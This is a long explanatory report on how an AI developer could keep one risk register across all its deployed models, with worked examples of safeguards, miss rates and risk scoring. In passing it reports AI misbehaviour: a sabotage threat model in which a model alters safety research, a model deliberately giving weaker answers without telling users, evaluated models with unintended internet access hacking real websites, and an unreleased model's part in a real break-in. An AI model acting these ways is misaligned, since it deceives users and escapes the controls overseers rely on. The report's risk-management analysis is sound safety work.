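# Keeping one risk register for all of an AI developer's deployed models

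## What a risk register for several AI models is

A risk register is an organisation's record of its risks. It lists each risk, its owner, its level, the safeguards that lower it and the work that remains. Chemical plants, banks and governments keep them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, cites Britain's National Risk Register, where an event ranks as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. An AI developer can keep a register too, but it usually has several models in use at once, and the models, the people who can access them and the safeguards around them keep changing.

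A hypothetical developer has four deployed models. The public can use an older model and a newer, more capable one. Vetted security researchers can use a version of the newer model that refuses fewer requests. Only the developer's own staff can use the fourth model, which is the most capable.

Real developers deploy several models at once. CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave a few customers in Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work, a new model called GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in discovering and exploiting security flaws. The same day, it opened an older model of the same kind, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to every customer in that tier.

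The combined risk of the four invented models depends on what each could help a malicious person do without safeguards, who can reach it and how, and which filters and checks act on it today. These filters and checks may have changed since launch. If the two public models share a filter, one fault in it exposes both. The internal model needs separate thought because, although strangers cannot misuse it, it may have access to the developer's code and research and could do damage there even without a malicious user.

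### The basic terms

A *deployment* is one model, with one set of safeguards, offered to one group of users through one route. The invented developer has four. It would have a fifth if it also sold the newer public model through a cloud company, because the route would differ and the filters might too. Anthropic separates some variants in a similar way. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) has one alignment assessment (a check for goals the developer did not intend) for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and another for Claude Gov. A developer's *portfolio* is all of its deployments at a given date, including internal ones.

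A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers a risk. Examples include a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, the vetting of users, and security around a model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run it. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the other safeguards.

A *threat model* describes how a model could lead to a particular serious harm. In one example, a person with little training in biology asks a public model for help with each laboratory step they could not do alone, and ends up with a known pathogen. In another, which Anthropic calls sabotage, no person intends harm, but a model that staff use for technical work alters the results of safety research, by mistake or in pursuit of its own goal. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how a model might enable it, or start from what a model can do and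 predict how people might misuse it, and good threat modelling typically combines both.

Risk depends on both the deployment and the threat model. In the invented case, the internal model might rank highest of the four for sabotage but lowest for the biology path, provided nobody steals it.

A register can hold three levels of risk for any such pair. *Inherent risk* is the risk without the safeguards, such as the risk from the biology path on the newer public model with its filter removed. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains if every recorded safeguard works as described, for instance if the filter catches what its tests suggest it should. *Current risk* is the risk with the safeguards as they stand today. If an engineer switched the filter off for one customer and forgot to switch it back on, current risk stays above residual risk until someone notices and restores it.

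Inherent and residual risk have near-equivalents in the rules that developers already follow. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-step test. A developer first asks whether a model has abilities that could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards. If it does, the developer asks whether the model is acceptable with the safeguards in place. Some call the limit used in this second step a residual risk threshold. The test has no separate step for current risk.

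A lapse at Anthropic shows why an AI developer should have a risk register. Between May 2025 and April 2026, outside vendors were collecting human ratings of the company's models, and part of their traffic did not pass through the biological-safety filters that should have been active. *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, an article in the regional Spanish-language outlet San Juan 8, gives this account, drawing on Anthropic's August 2026 report. About 50,000 people took part, in about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later rescanned the material and found 1,197 conversations of possible concern. It manually reviewed the external ones that were not tests of its defences and reported no clearly worrying use that would have given anyone a significant advantage towards a chemical or biological weapon. It still raised its risk estimate, because a safeguard it had thought active had been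 off for months while the recorded residual risk stayed the same.

### Three kinds of document

Developers publish several documents that touch on these matters, and readers easily confuse them.

A *system card* describes one model at release, covering what it can do, how it behaved in tests and usually something about its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish one whenever they release a model. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI revised its rules in 2025, it planned to publish reports on a model's capabilities and on its safeguards alongside each launch. Google, Meta and Microsoft have issued model cards, which are similar but usually shorter, with models such as Gemini, Llama and Phi.

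A *safety framework* is a set of rules in which a developer states in advance which capabilities would require which safeguards, and often when it would hold a model back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies that had published one as of December 2025, including all five developers just named. A framework can stay unchanged while a developer releases and retires a dozen models, so it reveals little about the risk on any particular day.

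A *company-wide risk assessment* covers everything a developer runs at a given date. Anthropic published the first under its current policy in February 2026, and described it as "not scoped to a single AI model" but as an assessment of the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally. Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk: very low for automated research, very low but not negligible for sabotage and for known chemical or biological weapons, and low "but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical or biological weapons. In its log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but these summary ratings are in words and so cannot be added up.

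Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system that the company calls only "Model 2". No other large developer appears to publish a document of this scope. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI in March 2026, Williams and Freund observed that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way, and hoped others would start doing so. They also noted that the contents broadly resemble what California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice already expect developers to provide. Regulators may therefore receive some of this information from other companies without the public seeing it.

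### Per release or across the company

The developers' frameworks differ in what they take as the thing to judge.

| Developer | Framework | Where the developer judges residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Across the company, in the Risk Report, with a system card for each release |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025); Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Per model, with a review at each stage from research to release |
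| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Per model, to go by how it defines its thresholds |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Per model and planned form of release |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Per model, before deployment |

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the model's residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI also records why it finds a model's risk acceptable and what might later overturn that judgement. The framework exists mainly to meet legal requirements, and when it came out, OpenAI (2026) said that the older *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) "remains the foundation". The *Preparedness Framework* also works model by model. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI placed a single model at its Critical level for cybersecurity and attached stronger safeguards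 to it.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but it had apparently not released a new version by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it moves to use by customers. This is more fine-grained than a single judgement at launch, and it covers internal use, but each review still assesses one model. OpenAI does draw on "insights from other deployed models" when it assesses a new one, but that is not the same as totalling the risk from all of them.

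Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as capability levels at which models may pose heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", which this report calls inherent risk. It derives them from the paths by which *a model* could cause that harm, so it appears to assess risk model by model, though the definition leaves unclear how the company judges the risk that remains after safeguards. Microsoft grades a model's capabilities from low to critical and tests before deployment whether its safeguards reduce the potential harm. Meta comes closest to judging deployments as defined above, because it considers whether it plans to keep the model closed, release it to a limited group, or make the weights open to all when it assigns a risk level, so the same model could receive two different levels. These three descriptions rest on METR's comparison and the Frontier Model Forum's earlier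 summary, and any of the companies may have revised its framework during 2026.

Judging one release at a time has advantages. Someone has to sign off on each release, and that is when a developer can most easily say no. If nearly all the risk comes from the most capable model, a careful assessment of that model may also capture most of the risk. Anthropic's February report relies on this idea. Its sabotage section analyses Claude Opus 4.6 at length and covers the other models in a short passage near the end. For known chemical and biological weapons, the report examines the most capable model under the company's stronger set of protections and the most capable one under the weaker set. So even a company-wide assessment takes shortcuts, which are reasonable as long as the other models add little risk. Checking that requires a list of those models and the safeguards each one has.

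A stack of system cards will not serve as that list. The cards carry different dates because releases overlap. Anthropic's share prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence", as Wang and Soni reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Safeguards and users also change after a card is published. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to a whole tier of customers months after that model's launch, and the vendor traffic at Anthropic went unfiltered for most of a year while the cards stayed the same. Some safeguards are also shared, meaning that several deployments depend on them. If the invented developer's two public models use one filter, its benefit appears in both cards, and a reader who adds up the two cards will treat the models' risks as separate even though both would rise if the filter failed. An unreleased model may have no card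 at all, yet OpenAI found in an investigation that one had taken part in a real break-in in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What outsiders can see

As of late 2026, no AI developer appears to publish its internal risk register, so public reports are indirect evidence of one. They show what a company was willing to publish about its risks on a given date, but not whether staff keep a row for each deployment, with an owner and a list of overdue actions, or gather the information again for every report.

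Some outside reviewers have seen more of Anthropic's internal information than the public has. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had a private version of the report and extensive other data from inside the company. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much AI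 was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes a company-wide assessment, and this was the only subject on which outsiders could compare that assessment with internal data.

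## Listing every deployment

A risk register starts with a list of every deployment, one per row, because a developer can't score the risk of a deployment it hasn't recorded. Listing models instead would put very different risks in the same row, although the list would be shorter and easier to keep.

### Why each row is a deployment

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). The two are the same model with different safeguards, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Filters check requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work on building advanced AI. When a filter flags a request, Fable 5 either refuses it or hands it to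 Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and tells the user.

The filters make a large difference to what users can do. Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing code to exploit a security flaw. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because the filters caught the requests and Opus 4.8 answered them. If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shared a row, the residual risk listed for cyberattacks would be wrong for one of them. Their inherent risk is the same, and so is the damage if someone stole the weights. The register can show this by giving both rows the same model identifier.

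Fable 5's row also has to name Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, which Nolan cites, Fable gave all the answers in at least 95% of its sessions. Opus 4.8 supplied some of the answers in the rest, so altering or retiring it would change the Fable deployment too. The row also needs a date to show which filters it describes, because they can change while the model stays the same. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to people who asked about building advanced AI, without telling them. After developers objected, Anthropic switched to openly refusing these requests or handing them over.

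OpenAI has similarly divided GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions, so the restricted and general versions each need a row in the register.

A workable test is to give two groups of users separate rows if one could lose a safeguard while the other kept it. A row for every small difference would make the list too long to manage. Ten thousand customers who use the same model through the same route, behind the same filter, can share a row, but a customer for whom an engineer has switched the filter off needs a separate one.

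### Where deployments hide

An appendix to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is probably the closest thing to a public list of deployments. It sorts the models Anthropic serves into eight rows, with columns for where people access them, how people use them, how capable the models are and what the company knows about their alignment. The appendix is useful partly because it shows how much detail can be lost when models are grouped into one row.

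**Cloud resellers.** Claude Opus 4.6 has one row, although customers could reach it through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. One row is enough if the same filters and monitoring apply on all four routes. If one cloud company runs an older version of a filter, or keeps the logs itself, that route is a different deployment. A reader of the appendix cannot tell whether the four routes differ in these ways.

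**Older models.** All the older commercial models also share a row, even though only some of them require Anthropic's stronger set of protections. A separate appendix lists 19 Claude models, going back to Claude 1, but doesn't mark which ones customers could still use. Older models can still pose risks because their safeguards may be lighter. In February, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 was widely used under the weaker set of protections.

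**Customer fine-tunes.** Some customers fine-tune models themselves, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Anthropic described these models' abilities as "presumably similar" to those of the originals and their alignment as "not evaluated". It also said that usage was generally small and that the most capable of the original models was Claude Haiku 4.5, so the risk may well be low. But even light fine-tuning can change more than a developer intends. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4.5 into a version of Claude Gov that would refuse fewer requests from government users with security clearances, and this version sometimes cooperated with apparent misuse beyond what the company had meant to allow. Anthropic tested this version, but it listed the alignment of the other Claude Gov versions as unknown and did not monitor how people used any of them.

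Anthropic exempts some customers from its filters after manually vetting them. These customers use the same model through the same route as everyone else, so a product catalogue would not list them separately. The February appendix has no row for them either.

**Internal agents.** An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. In February, Anthropic's staff occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, though usually with restricted permissions. Such prototypes are never launched, so they have no launch paperwork. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi noted that the August report included a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

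**Evaluation environments.** Developers often test a model with its safeguards off to find out how much harm it could do. For these tests, Anthropic trains versions that rarely refuse, which it also uses to produce training data for its filters. The February report calls one of these versions Opus 4.6 in a heading and Opus 4.5 in the introduction to the same passage. A register with exact version numbers would show which model it was.

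Tests can also affect people outside the company. thezvi writes that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic discovered this only through a later review. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says Anthropic now runs cyber evaluations by default in an isolated environment with no internet access, and that staff should verify the isolation before every evaluation. A row for an evaluation should therefore record its network access and any outside firm that runs it.

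**Contractors' platforms.** People whom a vendor pays to rate a model's answers are users too, and their access to the model may bypass its filters. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, published by The Next Web, describes a lapse in which this happened for eleven months.

Some filters are small AI models. Anthropic gives these a row in its appendix, and a register should too, because a filter model has its own versions and faults.

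### What goes in a row

The table lists the invented developer's four deployments and the possible fifth, through a cloud company. All the entries are invented.

| Deployment | Model version | Route | Users | Safeguards | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older public model | Older model | Developer's own website and API | Anyone with an account | Shared filter; misuse monitoring | Head of consumer products |
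| Newer public model | Newer model | Developer's own website and API | Anyone with an account | Shared filter; misuse monitoring | Head of consumer products |
| Newer model through a cloud company | Newer model | Cloud company's API | The cloud company's customers | Shared filter; cloud company holds the logs | Head of partnerships |
| Newer model for security research | Newer model, trained to refuse less | Separate API | Vetted security researchers | User vetting; misuse monitoring | Head of security products |
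| Internal model | Most capable model | Staff tools | Employees | Staff login; monitoring of agents; weight security | Head of research |

An API is an interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. The table separates the second and third rows because different companies hold the logs. If someone misused the newer model through the cloud company, the developer might have to ask that company for the evidence.

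A full row should also have a column for the tools and data that the model can access, which matters most for the internal model. Other columns should name any model that takes over flagged requests, as Opus 4.8 does for Fable 5, and record how long the developer keeps logs. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic retains business customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 so that it can manage malicious activity. Monitoring would be weaker on any route where it could not retain that data. The row also needs a status (in development, in use or retired) and the date when its owner last confirmed it.

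Owners should be free to write "unknown" instead of leaving a cell empty, which could mean there was nothing to report. Anthropic's "not evaluated" at least shows readers where work remains.

### Which internal models Anthropic reports on

A developer's internal list of deployments can be longer than the one it publishes. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, a Risk Report covers every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before the report's publication. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of models in a prior Risk Report, either from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research. At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

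A separate rule covers the months between reports. If Anthropic determines that an internal model's risks of these two kinds significantly exceed those of every model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

The August 2026 report is a good test of the rule because it discusses Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of "many different exploratory versions of models" that it trains and evaluates but does not intend to release. The report also discusses a Model 1, which thezvi describes as broadly similar to Mythos 5 and not expected to be widely used even inside the company.

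Whether Model 2's risks "significantly exceed" earlier ones depends on the measure and on which earlier model it is compared with. On Anthropic's index of general capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 was a modest step up from Mythos 5 but a large one from Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A less forthcoming company could have used the same figures to justify leaving Model 2 out.

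The basis for comparison has also changed. In version 3.0, which Williams and Freund quote, an internal model came into scope if it could pose significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's *public* models. Version 3.4 compares it with models in a prior Risk Report, some of which may be internal. Now that Model 2 has appeared in a report, a successor of similar strength could arguably be left out of the next one even if it were more dangerous than any public model. The wording also allows a stricter reading, in which the successor comes into scope if its risks significantly exceed those of the models in *any* earlier report. Anthropic could clarify which reading it intends.

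Other gaps are easier to see:

- The test for internal models covers misalignment and automated research. A version that rarely refuses questions about pathogens could be dangerous in the hands of an employee or a thief without meeting either condition.
- The 30 days between reports run from the day Anthropic reaches its conclusion about a model, and the policy sets no deadline for reaching it.
- The scope rule covers "publicly deployed" models without saying whether that includes a model, such as Mythos 5, that only vetted partners can use.
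- Covering a model does not mean covering each of its deployments. Anthropic could discuss Opus 4.6 at length and still miss a customer whose filter was off.

Anthropic has reasons to want a limit. Most exploratory models probably add little risk, and the August report already runs to 186 pages. Publishing details of unreleased models could also help competitors, or show thieves what is worth stealing. Where the law requires more than the policy does, including on internal models, Anthropic says it will respond in separate documents.

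These are good reasons to leave a model out of a public report, but much weaker reasons to leave it out of an internal register, where a basic row takes minutes to write and competitors cannot read it. Anthropic also needs a complete list to apply its own rule. The people deciding whether an internal model's risks are significantly greater need to know that the model exists and what staff are doing with it.

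### What banks do

Banks have kept lists of this kind for years. They use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold, and an error in one can be expensive. The main American guidance on managing this risk was a 2011 supervisory letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

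The new guidance describes a comprehensive inventory of models, both in use and under development, as common industry practice. An effective inventory holds enough information for a bank to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. But the guidance sets no enforceable standard, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice to banks from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

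The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), also known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These banks should keep complete and accurate information on every model that is in use, under development for use or decommissioned, and assess themselves against the principles at least once a year. The regulator still listed SS1/23 as current in January 2026.

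AI developers could follow the British approach and cover a model's whole life. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, so a list that began at release would have missed its first deployment. Retired models belong on the list too, because their weights may remain on a server where someone could steal them, and an old customer connection may still work.

Under the American guidance, a bank may decide that a model is immaterial because little depends on it. The bank still identifies the model, monitors its performance and watches for conditions that would make it matter more. An AI developer could do the same for its exploratory models, giving each a short row that notes what would trigger a proper assessment, such as wider use among staff or access to the company's code.

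American bank regulators judge a model's risk partly by its purpose and by how much depends on it, and they recommend further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. The reason for giving each deployment its own row in an AI developer's register is similar, although the risks differ. A bank mainly fears losing money through a wrong estimate or a good estimate put to the wrong use, while an AI developer has to worry about a model successfully helping a user make a weapon.

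### Checking that the list is complete

The developer can check the list by starting from records that other systems produce automatically, much as an accountant compares a company's books with its bank statements. This is a better check than asking team leaders whether the list looks right, because they will mostly check the deployments they already know about. No AI developer appears to have published a procedure for checking the list against such records.

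Serving endpoints, API keys and billing records are especially useful for checking the list. Serving endpoints are the addresses at which a model answers requests, API keys are codes that identify who sends them, and billing records show who paid for what. The developer exports all three for the same period and tries to match every entry to a row in the register by model version, route and user group. An entry that matches no row is either an unlisted deployment or an error in the records, and someone has to find out which. A row that matches no entry also needs explaining. The deployment may have closed, or its traffic may be going somewhere unexpected.

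Each kind of record misses some deployments. Billing records miss anything free, which may include internal use, testing and work by contractors. API keys can be misleading when a whole firm shares one, or when staff tools do not need one. The developer's own list of endpoints may omit those that a cloud company runs, as well as a copy of the model that a researcher has loaded onto a machine for an afternoon. Logs of who opened the weight files, and of which jobs ran on the company's AI chips, can reveal some of the deployments that the other records miss.

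Suppose the invented developer hires a firm to rate answers from its newer public model. An engineer sets up a separate endpoint for the raters and issues one key under the name of an internal project. The developer doesn't bill the firm, so the billing records show nothing unusual, and someone skimming the key list would mistake the key for a staff account. But the endpoint has no row in the deployment list. When someone asks why, the developer learns that outsiders are using the model and can then check whether the filter applies to them.

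The developer could prevent some of these surprises by making its serving software refuse to start an endpoint without a valid row number. Engineers in a hurry might reuse an old number, so the comparison would still be necessary. It would have to count traffic as well as endpoints, since a new group of users can arrive through an endpoint that already has a row.

The developer's own records don't cover every deployment. Claude Gov, for example, runs on classified networks, where Anthropic did not monitor usage as of February 2026. In such cases, the developer has to ask the customer or the cloud company to report regularly which versions are running and who can use them, and note in the deployment's row that the information comes from someone else. Neither these reports nor the developer's own records would show a stolen copy of a model.

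## Writing and scoring the entries

The list of deployments shows what the developer runs. The entries in the register describe how each deployment could lead to serious harm, how likely that is and what the developer is doing about it.

### What an entry contains

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, suggested that an AI developer's register should hold six things for each risk:

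- the owner, who is responsible for managing the risk
- the inherent and residual levels of risk for the riskiest model
- risk indicators, which are measurements that stand in for the risk itself, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills
- the state of the safeguards, with measurements of how well they work, such as the number of conversations a month in which users get past them
- the level that the safeguards must reach once a risk indicator reaches a given value, and the residual risk that should then remain
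- an action plan with deadlines, named people and resources

Staff can tell when they have to act from the link between risk indicators and safeguards. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Once the developer fixes two of the three variables (the tolerable risk, the test score and the strength of the safeguards), the third is determined. If a new version of the model scored 75%, the developer would have to strengthen its security, accept more risk or hold the model back. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that links like this one are still difficult to establish.

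Reporting only the riskiest model's risk level works well in a board summary, but it leaves out too much for a portfolio, where deployments of the same model can carry different residual risks. The model with the highest inherent risk may also have the best safeguards, and an older model could then have a higher residual risk.

A register for a portfolio needs an entry for each pairing of a deployment with a threat model, and each entry needs a few more fields. One names the deployment, and another records the current risk. At Anthropic, the recorded risk would have risen when vendor traffic began to bypass the filters, if someone had noticed. Every figure also needs a date and a source, so that readers can tell a miss rate from last week's test from one that an engineer guessed a year ago for a previous version.

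Finally, each entry should link to a separate record for each safeguard it shares with other entries. Staff can then correct a safeguard's miss rate once and see the change in every entry that depends on it. Some figures would soon be out of date if staff copied them into each entry by hand.

The entry should also record the owner's decision about the remaining risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that in safety engineering, the owner of a risk decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. British regulators expect companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows an owner to stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. An owner who runs a product has an interest in concluding early that this point has been reached. Campos and colleagues propose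 a separate executive, often called a chief risk officer, who challenges such decisions but does not own any risks.

### From a diagram to a table

Before scoring a risk, the owner has to work out how it could happen and which safeguards apply. A *bow-tie diagram* is a simple way to do this. It has an unwanted event in the middle, the possible causes on the left and the possible consequences on the right. Safeguards that could prevent the event go between it and its causes, and those that could limit the damage go between it and its consequences.

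For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), researchers had developers of AI agents fill in such a diagram for a risk they had already tried to reduce. The researchers asked how each cause related to the agent, which safeguards the team had applied, and what difficulties and trade-offs the team had faced. Someone compiling a register could interview owners in much the same way. The question about trade-offs seems especially useful, because somebody may later want to switch off a safeguard that annoys customers or slows down staff.

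*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an example in which the event is an AI model providing information on how to make a dangerous bioweapon. It places training data filters and testing by people who try to make the model misbehave before the event, and customer identity checks and censoring of the model's answers after it. The last two placements are debatable, because if the event is the moment when a user *receives* the information, a filter on answers and a check that keeps the user from opening an account both act before it. The owner has to define the event precisely, or two people could correctly draw the same deployment in different ways.

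A diagram can also make a deployment look safer than it is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which people lose control of a powerful AI agent. Its safeguards for after the event include coordinated international shutdown protocols, which no single developer could put in place. An entry should distinguish safeguards that work today from those that someone hopes to have. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes bow-ties as simple and quick to make, but warns that they can oversimplify and often only record what people already know.

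Separate diagrams for each risk become hard to manage when many risks share safeguards, so the developer can turn them into a table with a row for each risk and a column for each safeguard. From here on, D1 and D2 are the invented developer's older and newer public models, D3 is the newer model as used by vetted security researchers, and D4 is the newer model on a platform where contractors rate its answers. In the table, the event for all four is a user receiving help that leads to serious misuse. "Before" and "after" show whether a safeguard acts before or after that event, and all the entries are invented.

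| Risk | Shared filter | User vetting | Misuse monitoring | Monitoring of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, serious misuse | Before | No | After | No |
| D2, serious misuse | Before | No | After | No |
| D3, serious misuse | No | Before | After | No |
| D4, serious misuse | Before | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Internal model, sabotage | No | No | No | Before and after |

Each row shows what protects one deployment, and each column shows which deployments depend on one safeguard. D1, D2 and D4 all depend on the same filter, which would be easy to miss in three separate diagrams. D4 has two unknowns, so its owner has to find out whether the rating firm vets its contractors and whether the developer's monitoring covers their conversations.

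### Multiplying miss rates

Chemical engineers often estimate how much risk a set of safeguards leaves with *layer of protection analysis*. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American engineering body, published a guide to it under that title in 2001. The engineer estimates how often something would go wrong without the safeguards, then multiplies by the miss rate of each safeguard, or layer, in turn:

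*residual frequency = inherent frequency × miss rate of layer 1 × miss rate of layer 2 × …*

Suppose the pump that fills a tank fails to stop about once every ten years. An alarm then alerts an operator, who fails to act in time in one case out of ten. If the operator fails, an automatic valve shuts off the flow, but it sticks one time in a hundred. The tank would overflow 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

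An AI developer can do the same calculation for misuse by estimating how many people a year will try to use a deployment for serious harm, what share of them would succeed without a filter, and what share of attempts the filter misses. The results for the invented developer are below.

| Deployment | Attempts a year | Success rate without a filter | Miss rate | Serious misuse incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
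| D1, older public model | 200 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| D2, newer public model | 200 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| D3, newer model, vetted users, no filter | 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |
| D4, newer model, contractor platform | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

D2 would lead to one serious incident every ten years on average, and D4 to one every 400 years. D3 has a miss rate of 1 because no filter stops anything there. The internal model is missing because its main risk, sabotage, needs a different calculation.

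Leaving out the last multiplication gives the inherent risk, which is 0.2 incidents a year for D1, 2 for D2, 0.02 for D3 and 0.05 for D4. D3 has the lowest inherent risk but the second-highest residual risk, so a developer that ranked its deployments by inherent risk would look at it last.

Even D3's inherent figure partly reflects a safeguard. Vetting is presumably one reason only two people a year try to misuse D3, and the number would rise if anyone could sign up. The entry should therefore define "inherent" here as without the filter but with the vetting. The sum leaves out misuse monitoring because, in this example, monitoring acts after an incident, so it could reduce the harm but not the number of incidents.

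### When the multiplication fails

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm and the valve on the tank rely on the same sensor, a stuck sensor disables both, so an engineer should not count them as two layers.

A filter trained on examples of harmful and harmless requests tends to miss harmful requests unlike its examples. A second filter trained on the same examples will probably miss many of the same requests.

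Suppose the invented developer considers adding a second filter to D2, which has a residual risk of 0.1 incidents a year. The new filter reduces that risk only by catching harmful attempts that the first filter misses, and these may be the hardest to catch. If it misses 60% of them, the residual risk falls to 0.06. The developer would wrongly get 0.01 if it multiplied by the new filter's 10% miss rate, which comes from testing that filter on its own. The new filter can miss 60% of the hard cases but only 10% of all harmful attempts because the first filter misses just one attempt in twenty.

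The developer can avoid this mistake by running both filters on the same attempts and recording how many get past both. It could also choose a second safeguard that works differently, such as user vetting, which doesn't depend on how a request is worded. A patient attacker might still get past both the filter and the vetting.

The success rate and the miss rate can be correlated too. In D2, suppose that 20 of the 200 people who make an attempt are skilled and would succeed 10% of the time without a filter, while the other 180 would never succeed. The average success rate is still 0.01. Now suppose the filter misses 32% of the attempts by skilled people and 2% of the rest. The average miss rate is still 0.05, but the expected number of incidents is 20 × 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.64 a year. Multiplying the averages gives only 0.1, because it ignores the fact that the people who are best at causing harm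 are also best at getting past the filter. Splitting the entry by type of attacker would solve the problem if the developer had the data to do it.

Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker whose first 100 phishing attempts fail can use those failures to design the next one, so a calculation that treats attempts as independent will underestimate the risk. The register can reduce this problem by defining an attempt as everything one person does in pursuit of one goal. If a filter missed 5% of messages and each message were an independent try, a person who sent ten would get at least one through about 40% of the time.

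### Words or numbers

Many organisations avoid such sums by rating risks in words. They often use a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Britain's National Risk Register uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. A matrix is easy to read and does not imply that anyone knows the exact figures.

A risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one likelihood band covers yearly chances below 10%, the next covers 10% to 50%, and a single severity band covers 10 to 100 deaths. A 9% chance of 90 deaths falls in the lower likelihood band, and an 11% chance of 11 deaths falls in the higher one. The matrix therefore ranks the second risk above the first, although the first has about eight expected deaths a year and the second has about one.

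In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks. They can be worse than choosing at random when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Misuse of AI may well follow that pattern, since there are probably far more clumsy scams than attempts to start a pandemic.

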